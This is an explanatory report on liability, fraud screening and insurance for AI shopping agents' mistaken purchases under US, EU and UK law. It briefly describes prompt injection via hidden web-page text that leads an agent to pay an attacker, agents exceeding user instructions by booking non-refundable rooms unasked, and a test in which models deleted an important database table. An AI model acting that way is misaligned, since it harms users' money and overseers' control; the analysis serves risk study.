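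Agents also compare many offers quickly and navigate sites automatically, as Payments Industry Intelligence's *AI agents expose a costly blind spot in fraud prevention* points out. Programs that scrape prices or test stolen cards do the same. The article cites an estimate by Imperva, a security company, that bots produce 51% of internet traffic and malicious bots alone produce 37%. On those figures, nearly three-quarters of bot traffic is malicious, so a merchant who distrusts every bot is right more often than not, but would be wrong about most agents at the checkout if most of the agents that get there are shopping for real customers.

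There appears to be no public count of how often merchants decline legitimate agents. Chargebacks911 has warned that losses from these declines are growing, but it also sells software for handling agent purchases, as PYMNTS's *Chargebacks911 Prevents False Declines as Agentic Commerce Scales* reports. Its warning is plausible given how the fraud tools work, but it does not show how large the problem is.

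False declines are hard to count partly because they leave little evidence. Financial IT notes that a fraudulent payment that goes through often produces a chargeback, but a declined payment does not. The shopper may not notice the decline either. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* points out that the shopper may never take part in the checkout. If an airline declines an agent's purchase of tickets for a family, the agent might buy more expensive ones elsewhere without telling them. The airline's records would show a blocked bot, and the family would never know it had missed a cheaper fare.

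Errors from separate checks also add up. If the enforcement layer, the merchant and the bank each wrongly stop 1% of good purchases, and their errors are independent, about 3% of good purchases fail. Signed agent identities should reduce the merchant's share, because the merchant can check a signature instead of looking for mouse movements. A merchant could measure that share by letting through a small random sample of the low-value agent orders it would normally decline, then counting how many lead to fraud reports or chargebacks.

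## Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing?

If a mistaken purchase gets past the enforcement layer, the merchant and the bank, the user may have to bear the loss, or may be able to pass it to the bank, the merchant or the agent's provider (the company that offers the agent to the user, usually its developer). In the United States, who bears the loss depends on what went wrong and how the user paid. Regulation E covers payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments, and Regulation Z covers credit cards.

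| What went wrong | Example | Credit card | Debit card or bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used stolen credentials | A stranger books a room with the family's card | User loses at most $50, often nothing | User loses $50, $500 or more, depending on how soon they report it |
| The agent exceeded its instructions | It books the non-refundable hotel without asking | User is generally liable | User is generally liable |
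| The agent followed its instructions but chose badly | It books a refundable hotel beside a motorway | User is liable | User is liable |
| The merchant failed to deliver | The hotel has no room for the family | User can dispute the charge | Regulation E gives no right to a refund |

### Stolen credentials

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency responsible for both regulations, publishes this definition in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*. If a thief books a room with the family's debit card, the transfer is clearly unauthorised.

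The user's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits it to $50 if the user tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card is gone, and $500 if they take longer. If a thief spends $300 in those two days and another $900 before the user reports the card a week later, the user is liable for $50 of the first $300 plus the $900, capped at $500. The $900 counts only if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented that spending. If an unauthorised transfer appears on a statement and the user doesn't report it within 60 days, no cap applies to later transfers that a report would have prevented.

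Credit card users have stronger protection. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* limits their liability for unauthorized use to $50, however late they report it. They owe nothing if someone without authority orders online using only the details on the card.

According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, the debit rules also protect a user when a criminal hacks a company that holds the user's account details, or hacks the user's phone and pays through its wallet. Carelessness does not raise the user's liability limits. The user can't waive these rights by contract, so an agent provider's terms of service can't take away the user's claim against the bank.

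Prompt injection is harder to classify, for example when hidden text on a web page leads the agent to pay an attacker's fake hotel. The attacker never had the card, and the user had allowed the agent to use it. Regulation Z's official comments count a purchase as unauthorised if a person obtained the card or "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery", which seems to describe this attack. The matching comment in Regulation E mentions only a person who obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. A debit card user could argue that injection is like hacking a wallet, while the bank could reply that the payment came from an agent the user had given access to. Neither regulation mentions AI agents, so a court could decide either way.

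### An agent that exceeds its instructions

The hotel booking differs because the user did let the agent make purchases. Under Regulation E's comments, a consumer who gives someone access and authority to make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority. Regulation Z's comments have much the same rule for credit cards. Both give a family member and a co-worker as examples of the authorized person.

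An AI agent is not a "person" under Regulation E, which limits the word to people and organisations. A bank could argue that the user gave the company behind the agent access, or that the agent was only a tool the user used to make the payment. The user is probably liable under either reading. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Goodwin therefore calls the dispute between user and bank largely settled.

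An exception applies if the user has already told the bank that the other person may no longer make transfers. Switching off purchases in the agent's settings may not be enough, because the rule requires notice to the bank. A user who stops trusting an agent should tell both the bank and the company that provides the agent.

The user may also be bound by the contract with the hotel. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* explains that the Act generally makes the person who uses an electronic agent responsible for what it does. The Act's official comments describe such software as a tool with no will of its own, but add that courts may interpret the definition of "electronic agent" differently if agents learn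 to act autonomously.

The Act's rule for mistakes may not cover this one. Under section 10(2), an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the order if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, return anything that arrived, and not have benefited from it. This could help someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's ordering bot that has no confirmation screen.

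Stern and Greenwood argue that this section also lets users reverse mistakes by their own shopping agents, despite the provider's disclaimers. The official comments, however, limit section 10(2) to human errors and leave errors by an electronic agent to any agreed security procedure, the contract and the general law of mistake. On that reading, a person who types the wrong number into a shop's bot has a clearer right to cancel than one whose own agent misreads their instructions.

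The law of mistake excuses a buyer only in limited circumstances. Stern and Greenwood explain that the mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and seriously affect the person who made it, and that person must not bear the risk of it. Either the other party must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. A hotel in Paris, France, usually has no reason to suspect that a guest wanted Paris, Texas, but it might if the agent's reservation note mentions a conference in Texas. Similarly, an agent that sends "refundable rates only" with every order could give its user a better argument, because the hotel would have received an instruction that conflicts with a nonrefundable booking.

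### An agent that follows its instructions but chooses badly

Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight matching everything the user specified, but the passenger has one hour between flights to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could argue that the agent exceeded its authority because a usable ticket was an implied condition, while the provider could argue that the agent did exactly what the user asked.

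A Mondaq article on loss allocation calls a purchase "misauthorized" when the user delegated something, the agent was genuine and the merchant relied on a valid order, but the result isn't what the user agreed to. According to the article, the parties will often disagree about whether a purchase belongs in this category.

In a claim against the bank, the user is generally liable whether the agent exceeded its instructions or chose badly within them. The distinction matters much more in a claim against the provider. Breaking a clear instruction is evidence that the product failed, whereas a poor choice within the instructions may be the kind of judgement the user delegated. Wagman's proposed duty of loyalty would give the user a claim over such poor choices, which a check against the mandate cannot do.

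### Why the type of card matters

Suppose the family arrives and the hotel has no room. If the user paid by credit card, they can dispute the charge as a billing error, which covers goods or services that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* lists the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place as examples. The user must send written notice within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. The user doesn't have to pay the disputed $410 in the meantime.

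If the family paid by debit card, the money has already left their account. Regulation E's list of errors includes unauthorised and incorrect transfers, but not a merchant's failure to deliver. *Disputed Territory* (2020), from the US credit union association NAFCU, confirms that the right to recover money for undelivered goods comes from Regulation Z, not Regulation E. Card networks' own chargeback rules may still help a debit card user.

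The billing-error rules don't cover the quality of something the user accepted, such as a dirty hotel room. But a credit card user can raise most of their claims against the merchant with the card issuer, up to the amount they still owe for the purchase. They must first try in good faith to settle with the merchant. The purchase must also exceed $50 and have taken place in the user's home state or within 100 miles of their address. The amount and location requirements don't apply if the merchant has certain close ties to the issuer. State law determines where an online purchase took place, so a family that books a distant hotel from home may also have to argue about where the purchase happened.

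None of these rights clearly covers an agent's mistake. If the agent orders 100 mugs and the shop sends 100, the shop has delivered what it agreed to. The user could refuse the parcel and say they never accepted the goods, but the regulation's example of a refusal involves goods that do not match the contract. The user has an even weaker case with the non-refundable room, because the hotel is ready to provide it.

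Goodwin nevertheless expects some users who are disappointed with an agent's choice to dispute the charge as a failure of acceptance or delivery. If the dispute succeeds, the issuer credits the user and the merchant bears the loss in practice. Merchants with many chargebacks also risk penalties or losing their payment processor. A large merchant may be able to pass these losses to the agent platform by contract, but a small hotel probably can't.

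The issuer's investigation may not reveal who is right. The steps Regulation Z suggests for a claim of unauthorised use include comparing the purchase with earlier ones and checking where the goods went. These steps are good for detecting theft, but an agent that misunderstood its user will usually have sent the goods to the right address and may have used a familiar shop. An honest complaint about the agent can therefore look like a false claim of theft.

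### Business payments

Businesses have less protection when they send money directly from a bank account. Wire transfers and other commercial payment orders fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model business laws that every state has adopted in nearly the same form. Under the Arizona Legislature's version, *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders*, an order binds the business "whether or not authorized" if the bank and the business agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

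A company might let an agent sign payment orders with a secret key. An attacker changes the account number on a $25,000 invoice, the agent signs the order, and the bank verifies the signature. The bank has done what the parties agreed, so the company probably bears the loss.

Article 4A lets a business shift some losses back to the bank if it can prove that the person behind the order had no inside role and did not get access through the business. Under the New York text in Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, access through the business includes obtaining security information from a source that the business, as the bank's customer, controls, "regardless of how the information was obtained or whether the customer was at fault". That information includes software. If an attacker took the agent's key from the company's own server, the company would find it very hard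 to use this exception, even if its security was good.

Company credit cards are an exception because Regulation Z's $50 limit also applies to business cardholders. However, an organisation that gets ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to waive that limit. A business that plans to give agents their own cards should check whether it has already waived it.

### The user against the provider

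A user who can't get the $410 back from the bank or the hotel may seek it from the agent's provider. Proskauer expects courts to begin with the provider's terms of service, which usually leave the risk with the user. Terms for early agent devices disclaimed responsibility for what the products did, and some also required users to cover the provider's costs if someone else sued. Business customers face similar terms. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large provider whose commercial terms make the customer "solely responsible" for mistakes by its AI.

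A court may refuse to enforce such terms if the provider hid them on its website or if they are extremely one-sided. Damages caps may also have exceptions. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should buy ten chairs at $100 each but gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times, spending $100,000 instead of $1,000. Mayer Brown suggests that the customer might allege gross negligence to recover more than the contract's cap.

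If the terms don't settle the matter, a court may use the law that governs human agents. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* sets out the main concepts, which would apply to the hotel as follows:

- **Express authority** comes from the user's instructions and settings, such as "ask before buying anything non-refundable".
- **Implied authority** comes from past conduct. If the user let the agent book several non-refundable rooms without objecting, the provider could argue that another one was acceptable.
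- **Apparent authority** depends on what the hotel could reasonably believe from the user's conduct. It helps the hotel keep the money, but says little about whether the provider did its job.
- **Ratification** happens when the user knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act. A family that learns about the booking and stays in the room anyway may lose its claim.

Proskauer also identifies a weakness in treating an agent as only the user's tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act traces the intention behind a contract to the "programming and use" of the machine, but the provider, not the user, does the programming. If the provider designed the agent to prefer a partner's hotels, it is less reasonable to treat the choice as the user's alone.

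A user could also sue outside contract law. At a panel in October, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, mentioned negligence, product liability and the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). To prove negligence, the user must show that the provider owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused a legally recognised injury. A product liability claim depends on whether the agent counts as a product. Many states also restrict both kinds of claim when the only loss is money, which would be a serious obstacle to a claim over a $410 hotel.

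The AI Agent Accountability Act, which two US senators announced on 1 October 2026, would probably not change who bears the loss from a mistaken purchase. The bill would create civil and criminal liability when agents hack systems, according to Dickinson Wright, but booking the wrong room through an ordinary checkout isn't hacking.

The answer might change if the provider also supplied the wallet. Under Regulation E, a company that issues a means of access to an account and agrees to provide electronic transfers counts as a financial institution, even if another bank holds the money. It must then investigate errors that users report. Under the regulation's comments, consumers are not liable for erroneous transfers by a financial institution's employee. A user could argue that this rule should also cover the institution's own AI agent, but a court would have to extend it from employees to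 software.

### What the layer's records can prove

The outcome of many of these disputes will depend on who has the better evidence. The user knows what they meant, the hotel knows what it sold, the payment firm knows what it processed, and the provider knows what the agent did. The layer's records can connect some of these facts.

| Question | Useful record | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
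| Did this agent place the order? | A signature made with the agent's key | Whether someone else had taken control of the agent |
| What did the user ask for? | The original instruction and its time | What the user meant by it |
| Did the user approve the booking? | The approval and a copy of the screen | Whether the user read the refund terms |
| What did the hotel offer? | The hotel's signed checkout | Whether the hotel described the room truthfully |
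| Why did the agent choose this hotel? | The pages and messages it read, and the other offers it found | How much each of these affected the model |

A second article on Mondaq, from October 2026, warns that three situations may look alike early in a dispute: a genuine agent misread its instructions, a criminal took control of it, or a criminal's agent impersonated it. The records could help tell them apart. An impostor should lack a valid signature, unless it stole the key. If a criminal took control through prompt injection, the log may contain the injected text. If the signature is valid and the log contains nothing suspicious, a misreading becomes more likely.

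The legal weight of a valid signature depends on the type of payment. For a business payment under Article 4A, passing the agreed security procedure can decide the case. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a security procedure is only one piece of evidence about who placed an order and carries no special presumption. A layer's operator therefore shouldn't promise that a signed record will settle every dispute.

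Records also have to be kept long enough to be used in a dispute. If a charge first appears on a credit card statement 30 days after the purchase, the user has another 60 days to report it, and the issuer may take 90 more to respond. That adds up to about six months, and a lawsuit could begin much later. The October article advises companies to secure contractual access to the agent's logs and to make sure they can preserve those logs in a form a court would accept.

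Finally, the company that owns the records may have an interest in the result. A log showing that the layer received the words "non-refundable" and still allowed the booking would help the user and embarrass the operator. If the user received a signed copy at the time of purchase, as AP2 provides with its receipts, the evidence would be harder to lose or change later.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

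European payment law gives more weight to the payer's consent. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies consenting, the bank's record of the card's use does not necessarily prove that they did. The payer bears at most €50 of an unauthorised payment, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 are similar, with a limit of £35.

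Neither law contains the American comment that makes a user fully liable when someone exceeds the authority the user gave them. A user can therefore more easily argue that agreeing to refundable bookings was not consent to a non-refundable one. The bank could answer that the user agreed to treat the agent's credential as consent. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* says the UK has no specific guidance on who is liable when an agent orders too much, pays the wrong merchant or misreads its instructions. It suggests that contracts should define when an agent acts on the consumer's behalf.

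Under both the directive and the UK regulations, a payer can also claim a refund of an authorised card payment within eight weeks if they didn't approve an exact amount and the merchant charged more than they could reasonably have expected. This might help a user whose overnight agent books a room for €4,100, but not one whose agent books a non-refundable room at the €410 they expected.

Consumer law fills some of the gaps. Shoppers in the EU and UK can usually return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, so the buyer of the 100 mugs could send them back and might pay only for postage. The right does not cover airline tickets or hotel rooms booked for particular dates. If a merchant breaks its contract, section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act makes the credit card company liable too, provided the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. Debit card users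 do not have this protection, as in the United States.

A UK consumer may have a better claim against the provider than an American consumer would. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to perform services with reasonable care and skill, and they can't exclude that duty in their terms. If a paid booking agent ignored a clear instruction to ask before booking, the user would have a plausible claim, although the provider could argue that reasonable care doesn't require perfect results.

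The EU's new Product Liability Directive would cover neither the lost €410 nor the leaked passport details. It treats software, including AI, as a product, but it covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of personal users' data. Purely financial losses and privacy violations do not trigger liability by themselves. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

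### Who should bear the loss?

The simplest proposal is to make the user pay, since the user chose to delegate. This is close to the US rule for banks. It lets merchants rely on orders without investigating each customer's instructions, and it gives users a reason to set sensible limits. But users can't inspect or repair the agent's software, and a user who gave a clear instruction has already done most of what they could to prevent the mistake.

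Others would make the provider pay when its agent goes beyond the user's instructions. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear such losses (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). The attorney also warned that terms of service might not fully protect an agent's makers if the agent mishandles users' money, and named product liability as a possible basis for consumer lawsuits (Hill, *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*, 2026). This is an enforcement official's opinion, not a court ruling, but providers that rely on their disclaimers should take it seriously.

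Nirav Kamdar, Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, said that the customer could be responsible for failing to specify safeguards, while the regulated company behind the agent could be responsible if the agent acts outside a clear mandate (Lukka, 2026, *BFSI Summit*). Under this rule, the company would pay for the non-refundable hotel and the user would pay for the one beside the motorway. The rule might encourage companies to keep mandates vague, because an agent can't easily exceed a vague mandate.

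A third approach places the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already does something like this when two parties agree on a way to detect errors. If one of them skips the check and the check would have caught the error, the other can cancel. For the hotel, the answer would depend on why the booking went wrong:

| Cause | Who could probably have prevented it most cheaply |
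|---|---|
| The hotel left the refund terms out of its checkout | Hotel |
| The hotel supplied the terms, but the agent ignored the user's instruction | Provider |
| The user saw "no refund" on the approval screen and approved it | User |
| The user never mentioned refunds, and the agent did not show the terms | Provider, if showing them was easy |

If a provider can check the refund terms for a few cents, making it pay for losses from terms it missed gives it a good reason to check, since the expected loss in the earlier example was $8.20 per booking. But somebody has to investigate each case, and an investigation could easily cost more than the hotel booking.

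A workable rule for small purchases would probably need to be simpler. The provider could pay when the agent breaks a recorded instruction, the merchant when the merchant leaves out or misstates important terms, and the user in all other cases. If the provider can't produce the instruction, the user's reasonable account of it could be accepted, so that providers can't avoid liability by keeping poor records. Some users would still make false claims, and small developers might find the losses hard to absorb.

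American Express has committed to cover errors by registered agents, which goes beyond what US law requires of a card issuer. A user whose agent isn't registered has only the ordinary rights of a credit card holder. The limits that a customer approves under the company's Intent Intelligence framework would be a natural standard for judging errors, and an error would be much easier to prove when a booking breaks one of those limits than when the agent chooses poorly within them. As both issuer and network, American Express can repay the customer before anyone works out whether the hotel, the developer or the customer was at fault. It would also have a reason to deregister agents that make expensive mistakes.

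## Can the risk be priced and insured?

Suppose the agent finds the non-refundable hotel at 3 a.m., when nobody is awake to review the booking. The layer could still allow it and have someone else cover the expected loss of $8.20. If the room is worth $60 to the family, as in the earlier cost example, paying $9 for that cover is better than missing the room.

An underwriter can cover the risk by charging a premium and promising to pay if a specified loss occurs. Escrow instead leaves a payment with a third party until the work is done. Another option is collateral, money that the agent's provider puts up and forfeits if the agent fails, which also gives the provider a reason to prevent the loss.

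### Escrow and cover for a single job

The Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), published in April 2026, combines all three. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a complement to safety research, which can make failures rarer but can't rule them out. Hua says in Lichtenberg's *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (2026) that "probability is not a guarantee." Some of the paper's authors work for t54.ai, a startup that publishes the standard's software.

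ARS treats the agent's fee separately from the money the agent handles. If an agent makes a slide deck, only the fee is at risk, so holding it in escrow is enough. An agent that exchanges currency or books a hotel needs the user's money before anyone can check the result, so the user can also buy insurance.

The standard is a state machine, which means that a job is always in one defined state and only certain actions can move it to another. Every job goes through request, negotiation, transaction and evaluation before it closes, unless someone cancels it. In the paper's example, a user wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

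1. The user's assistant offers a fee of $0.50, the exchange agent asks for $2, and both sign an agreement that defines success.
2. The assistant locks the $2 in escrow.
3. An underwriter quotes a premium of $0.20 and asks for $1 of collateral. The user pays the premium and the exchange agent locks the $1.
4. The assistant approves the release of the $10, together with either the user or the underwriter.
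5. The exchange agent makes the trade and submits the bank's receipt.
6. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement and passes or fails the job.

If the job passes, the exchange agent receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it instead sends the $10 to the wrong account, the evaluator fails the job, the escrow returns the fee, and the exchange agent forfeits its collateral. The user files a claim, and the underwriter pays the loss up to the policy's limit, assumed in the table to be at least $10.

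| Party | Job succeeds | Job fails |
|---|---|---|
| User | Has the Canadian dollars, for $2.20 in fee and premium | Gets back the $10 and the $2 fee, but not the $0.20 premium |
| Exchange agent | Earns $2 | Earns nothing and loses $1 |
| Underwriter | Earns $0.20 | Loses $8.80 after keeping the collateral |

At these prices, the underwriter makes money only if fewer than about 2.2% of such jobs fail.

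If the exchange agent refuses to post collateral, the user can either sign an override and accept the whole risk or let the job end. The user also has to sign for the premium, so ARS would not yet solve the problem of a transaction at 3 a.m. unless someone woke up to accept the quote.

In the hotel case, an evaluator could see from the receipt that the rate was non-refundable, but would have a reason to fail the job only if the signed agreement required a refundable rate or the user's approval. Hua and colleagues suggest using AP2 or Mastercard's format to establish what the user authorised, and ARS to decide where the money goes afterwards. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for clearing agents' payments, matches each possible outcome of such a job to an instruction a payment system can carry out.

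### What the simulation assumed and found

Hua and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated jobs that put users' money at risk. Half the jobs involved less than about $55. Each job had its own chance of failure, 15% on average, which the researchers assumed without trying to match real failure rates.

The underwriter set its premium with this formula:

premium = *p* × (*M* − *D*) × (1 + *λ*)

Here *p* is the estimated chance of failure, *M* is the money at stake, *D* is the collateral and *λ* is the underwriter's margin. The required collateral rises with the estimated risk. Under one tested setting, a $410 booking with a 2% chance of failure would need $58 of collateral and a premium of $7.04 before any margin. At 15%, it would need $155 of collateral and a premium of $38.28.

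When the underwriter added no margin to the premium, users chose cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their losses fell by 61% compared with a market that had no underwriter. With a margin of 100%, which doubles the premium, users chose cover for only 12.6% of jobs and losses fell by 24%. The loss figures exclude premiums. With no margin, users as a group pay about as much in premiums as the underwriter pays out, so they mainly gain protection from a large individual loss, plus any collateral the agents forfeit.

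Collateral also deterred some jobs. The more an agent had to post, the less likely it was to agree, and half of the users whose agent refused abandoned the job. Failures fell by 12% to 23%, depending on the margin. But very few simulated jobs were more likely to fail than to succeed, so most of the jobs that collateral stopped would have succeeded.

The underwriter knew the true risk of every job but still finished 1,412 in debt when it charged no margin. With a margin of 10%, it finished 3,419 ahead. Under the formula, an underwriter with no margin breaks even on average, so the debt was bad luck. Another set of random draws might have ended in profit, but an underwriter with no margin has nothing to absorb the losses from a bad run.

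Underestimating the risk was much worse. When the underwriter missed all of it, the premium fell to zero, users insured 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended 67,483 in debt. High uptake is therefore poor evidence that a policy is priced correctly.

### A reserve that each action draws down

An enforcement layer could also set aside one sum to cover everything an agent does. *Insuring Every Action* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, May 2026) presents a framework for this. Before an action runs, the layer calculates a toll, a cautious estimate of how much more the action could lose than a safe substitute. If the toll fits within the remaining reserve, the layer deducts it and releases the action. Otherwise it runs the substitute or passes the action to a person.

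Chen sorts actions into seven classes, using the tool's specification instead of the model's description of what it is doing.

| Class | Example | If the toll doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Search fares | No toll |
| Add a record | Save a note about a hotel | No toll |
| Small payment | Issue a $10 coupon | No toll, within limits on the total |
| Change a record | Update an address | Show the change without making it |
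| Destroy something | Delete an account | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Issue a $500 refund | Draft it for a person to approve |
| Commit to an outside party | Book a hotel | Pass it to a person |

Suppose the family complains about its room, and the hotel's customer-service agent can offer refunds against a reserve of $100. In one of Chen's tests, payments to one customer require no reserve until they total $50, then $1.50 of reserve for each dollar above that. The toll for a new payment is the amount it adds to the required reserve.

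| Proposed payment | Total if paid | Reserve required | Toll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 refund | $80 | $45 | $45 | Paid, leaving $55 |
| Another $60 refund | $140 | $135 | $90 | Too large for $55, so a person decides |
| $10 coupon | $90 | $60 | $15 | Paid, leaving $40 |

The layer doesn't return a toll when a payment turns out to be correct, so the agent has less freedom as the day goes on, even if it makes no mistakes.

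Chen's formula uses the customer's total because pricing each payment separately left a loophole. With a reserve of 500, the layer blocked a $500 refund, which had a toll of 675, but allowed ten $50 coupons because each had a toll of zero. Under the new formula, the ten coupons together also have a toll of 675, and the layer blocks them before any money is paid out.

The framework guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − *α*, total losses stay at or below total tolls throughout the run. If *α* is 5%, the hotel in the example has at least a 95% chance of losing no more than its $100 reserve. The proof assumes that each toll covers its action's loss except with some small probability, given everything that has happened so far, and that these probabilities add up to no more than *α*. The chance that at least one toll is too low is then at most *α*.

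In a run of 100 actions with *α* at 5%, each toll can be too low only 0.05% of the time, or once in 2,000 actions. This is hard to check because a toll with exactly that failure rate would show no failures in most samples of 1,000 actions. Chen had not yet tested this assumption on separate data.

The "Authority Frontier" curve shows how much of an agent's proposed activity the layer releases at each level of reserve. Chen measured it in four settings, giving more weight to more consequential actions.

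| Setting | Reserve needed to release half of the activity |
|---|---|
| Simulated refund desk | 289 |
| Recorded retail tasks | 576 |
| Recorded airline tasks | 1,014 |
| Database maintenance | 6,457 |

Chen attributes the 22-fold range to how hard each setting's worst actions are to undo. The exact amounts depend on the losses Chen assigned to those actions, so an operator couldn't copy them.

Chen also let three models work on a live database, with two tasks and five runs of each. With a reserve of 500, the layer prevented all the losses that occurred without it. Deleting an important table had a toll of about 6,359, which was more than the reserve, so a simple ban would have worked equally well. With a reserve of 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs and the third did so in two. If the reserve covers the toll of a harmful action, the layer therefore doesn't stop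 the action and only ensures that there is money to pay for the damage.

### Scarce data that ages quickly

Both designs need good estimates of how often agents fail. Hua and colleagues consider making these estimates harder than moving the money. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li argues from an actuary's perspective that estimation is hard because records of what an agent did are sparse and the same agent may behave differently next time.

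Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, add that the available data goes out of date. The length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's insurance claims may concern a very different product. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which planned to sell standards, audits and liability cover for agents when Fortune (2025) profiled it. The company therefore has an interest in the report's conclusion that insurers should build this market, although its many co-authors include people from other insurers, universities and AI companies.

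As a remedy, they propose basing prices on tests of the agent as well as past claims, and pooling incident data across insurers. They point out that insurers priced nuclear accidents quite accurately in the 1970s with very little data, helped by their own engineers and inspections.

Purchases are probably easier to price than most other things agents do, because they are numerous and many errors show up within weeks. An operator could measure a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point from about 3,000 bookings. The fair premium for the $410 hotel would be between $6.15 and $10.25. But the operator might have to repeat the measurement whenever the developer changed the model.

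### The same mistake in thousands of bookings

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an underwriter covers 10,000 agent bookings of $410, each with a 2% chance of error. If the errors are independent, it will pay about $82,000 and very rarely more than $100,000. Suppose instead that all the agents use the same model, and there is a 2% chance that an update makes them all misread refund terms. The average loss is still $82,000, but the underwriter has a 2% chance of owing $4.1 million.

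According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. They note some protections: each company offers several families of models, most application developers keep a backup from another supplier, and suppliers fix known flaws quickly. A backup helps in an outage, but not if the main model is running normally and making a mistake nobody has noticed.

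Neither design deals with this risk. Hua and colleagues simulated each failure as independent of the others. Chen's guarantee allows for related errors within one reserve, but thousands of separate reserves could still run short on the same day. Insurers handle the problem by setting low limits, in the tens of millions of dollars, and excluding some failures of the companies that supply the models. These exclusions would leave businesses uninsured in some of the cases where the most customers lose money at once.

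### Less care after buying cover

A user who will get the $410 back has less reason to read the refund terms. If careful users catch 65% of errors, as one group in Yan's study did with the unrequested insurance, the underwriter's expected cost is $2.87 per booking. If users stop reading because they are insured, the cost rises to $8.20, and a premium based on careful users covers only about a third of the claims. The ARS simulation didn't include this effect.

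The usual answer is a deductible, the amount the user pays before cover begins. If a review takes effort the user values at $1 and the chance of error is 2%, the deductible must be at least $77 for the review to be worthwhile. That is a large share of a $410 booking, and it would leave most everyday purchases without cover.

Policies can also discourage human review more directly. Gadget's *aiSure insures against AI errors* describes a Munich Re product, now sold in South Africa, that covers decisions an AI system makes by itself. If a person reviews or approves the output, professional indemnity insurance covers the loss instead. A business that adds an approval step might therefore make fewer mistakes but lose aiSure cover for those it still makes.

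### Harm that money doesn't repair

If the agent sends the family's passport details to a stranger, an insurer can pay for new passports but can't get the copies back. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure privacy harm in money, and Chen leaves it out of the tolls. If a layer priced the passport message anyway, an agent with a large enough reserve could send it. Prohibitions and human review suit such actions better than pricing does, and insurance can help with the costs if those controls fail.

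### What insurers sold and excluded in 2026

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mentioned the risk nor charged for it. Insurers have started to remove this cover, and some standard policies now contain an "absolute AI exclusion", according to an AFP report in Newsmax, *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* says these exclusions have appeared in certain policies for directors' liability, professional errors and fiduciary duties.

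Other insurers sell cover that names AI, mostly to businesses:

| Company | What it covers | Limits or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by AI systems, for companies that build or use them | Excludes failures caused by exceptional market conditions |
| Armilla | AI liability | Tests the model first; excludes medical diagnosis and mental health |
| Founder Shield | Clients' losses from AI malfunctions, within professional cover | Charges extra for cases such as an agent ordering too much stock |
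| Corgi | AI failures, as an addition to technology liability policies | Customers choose from several modules |
| Cowbell | Smaller US businesses' own losses and claims against them | Available from 1 January 2027 |

The Munich Re exclusion comes from Swissinfo's Spanish version of the AFP report, *Contratar un seguro contra los errores de la IA ya es posible*. The Corgi entry comes from a Corgi press release.

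Cowbell's policy, announced on 10 November 2026, most closely matches the errors an enforcement layer is meant to catch. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy applies when an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or fails to stay within established controls. In one of Cowbell's examples, an agent misreads approval statuses and pays some suppliers twice, and one of them goes into liquidation before returning the money. Cowbell considers how well a business monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what controls apply, so a business with a good enforcement layer might get better terms.

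If a travel site bought this policy and its agent booked the non-refundable hotel without asking, the site might be able to claim for what it owed the family. The family couldn't buy the policy, and would depend on the site, the card issuer or a promise like the one American Express has made for registered agents.

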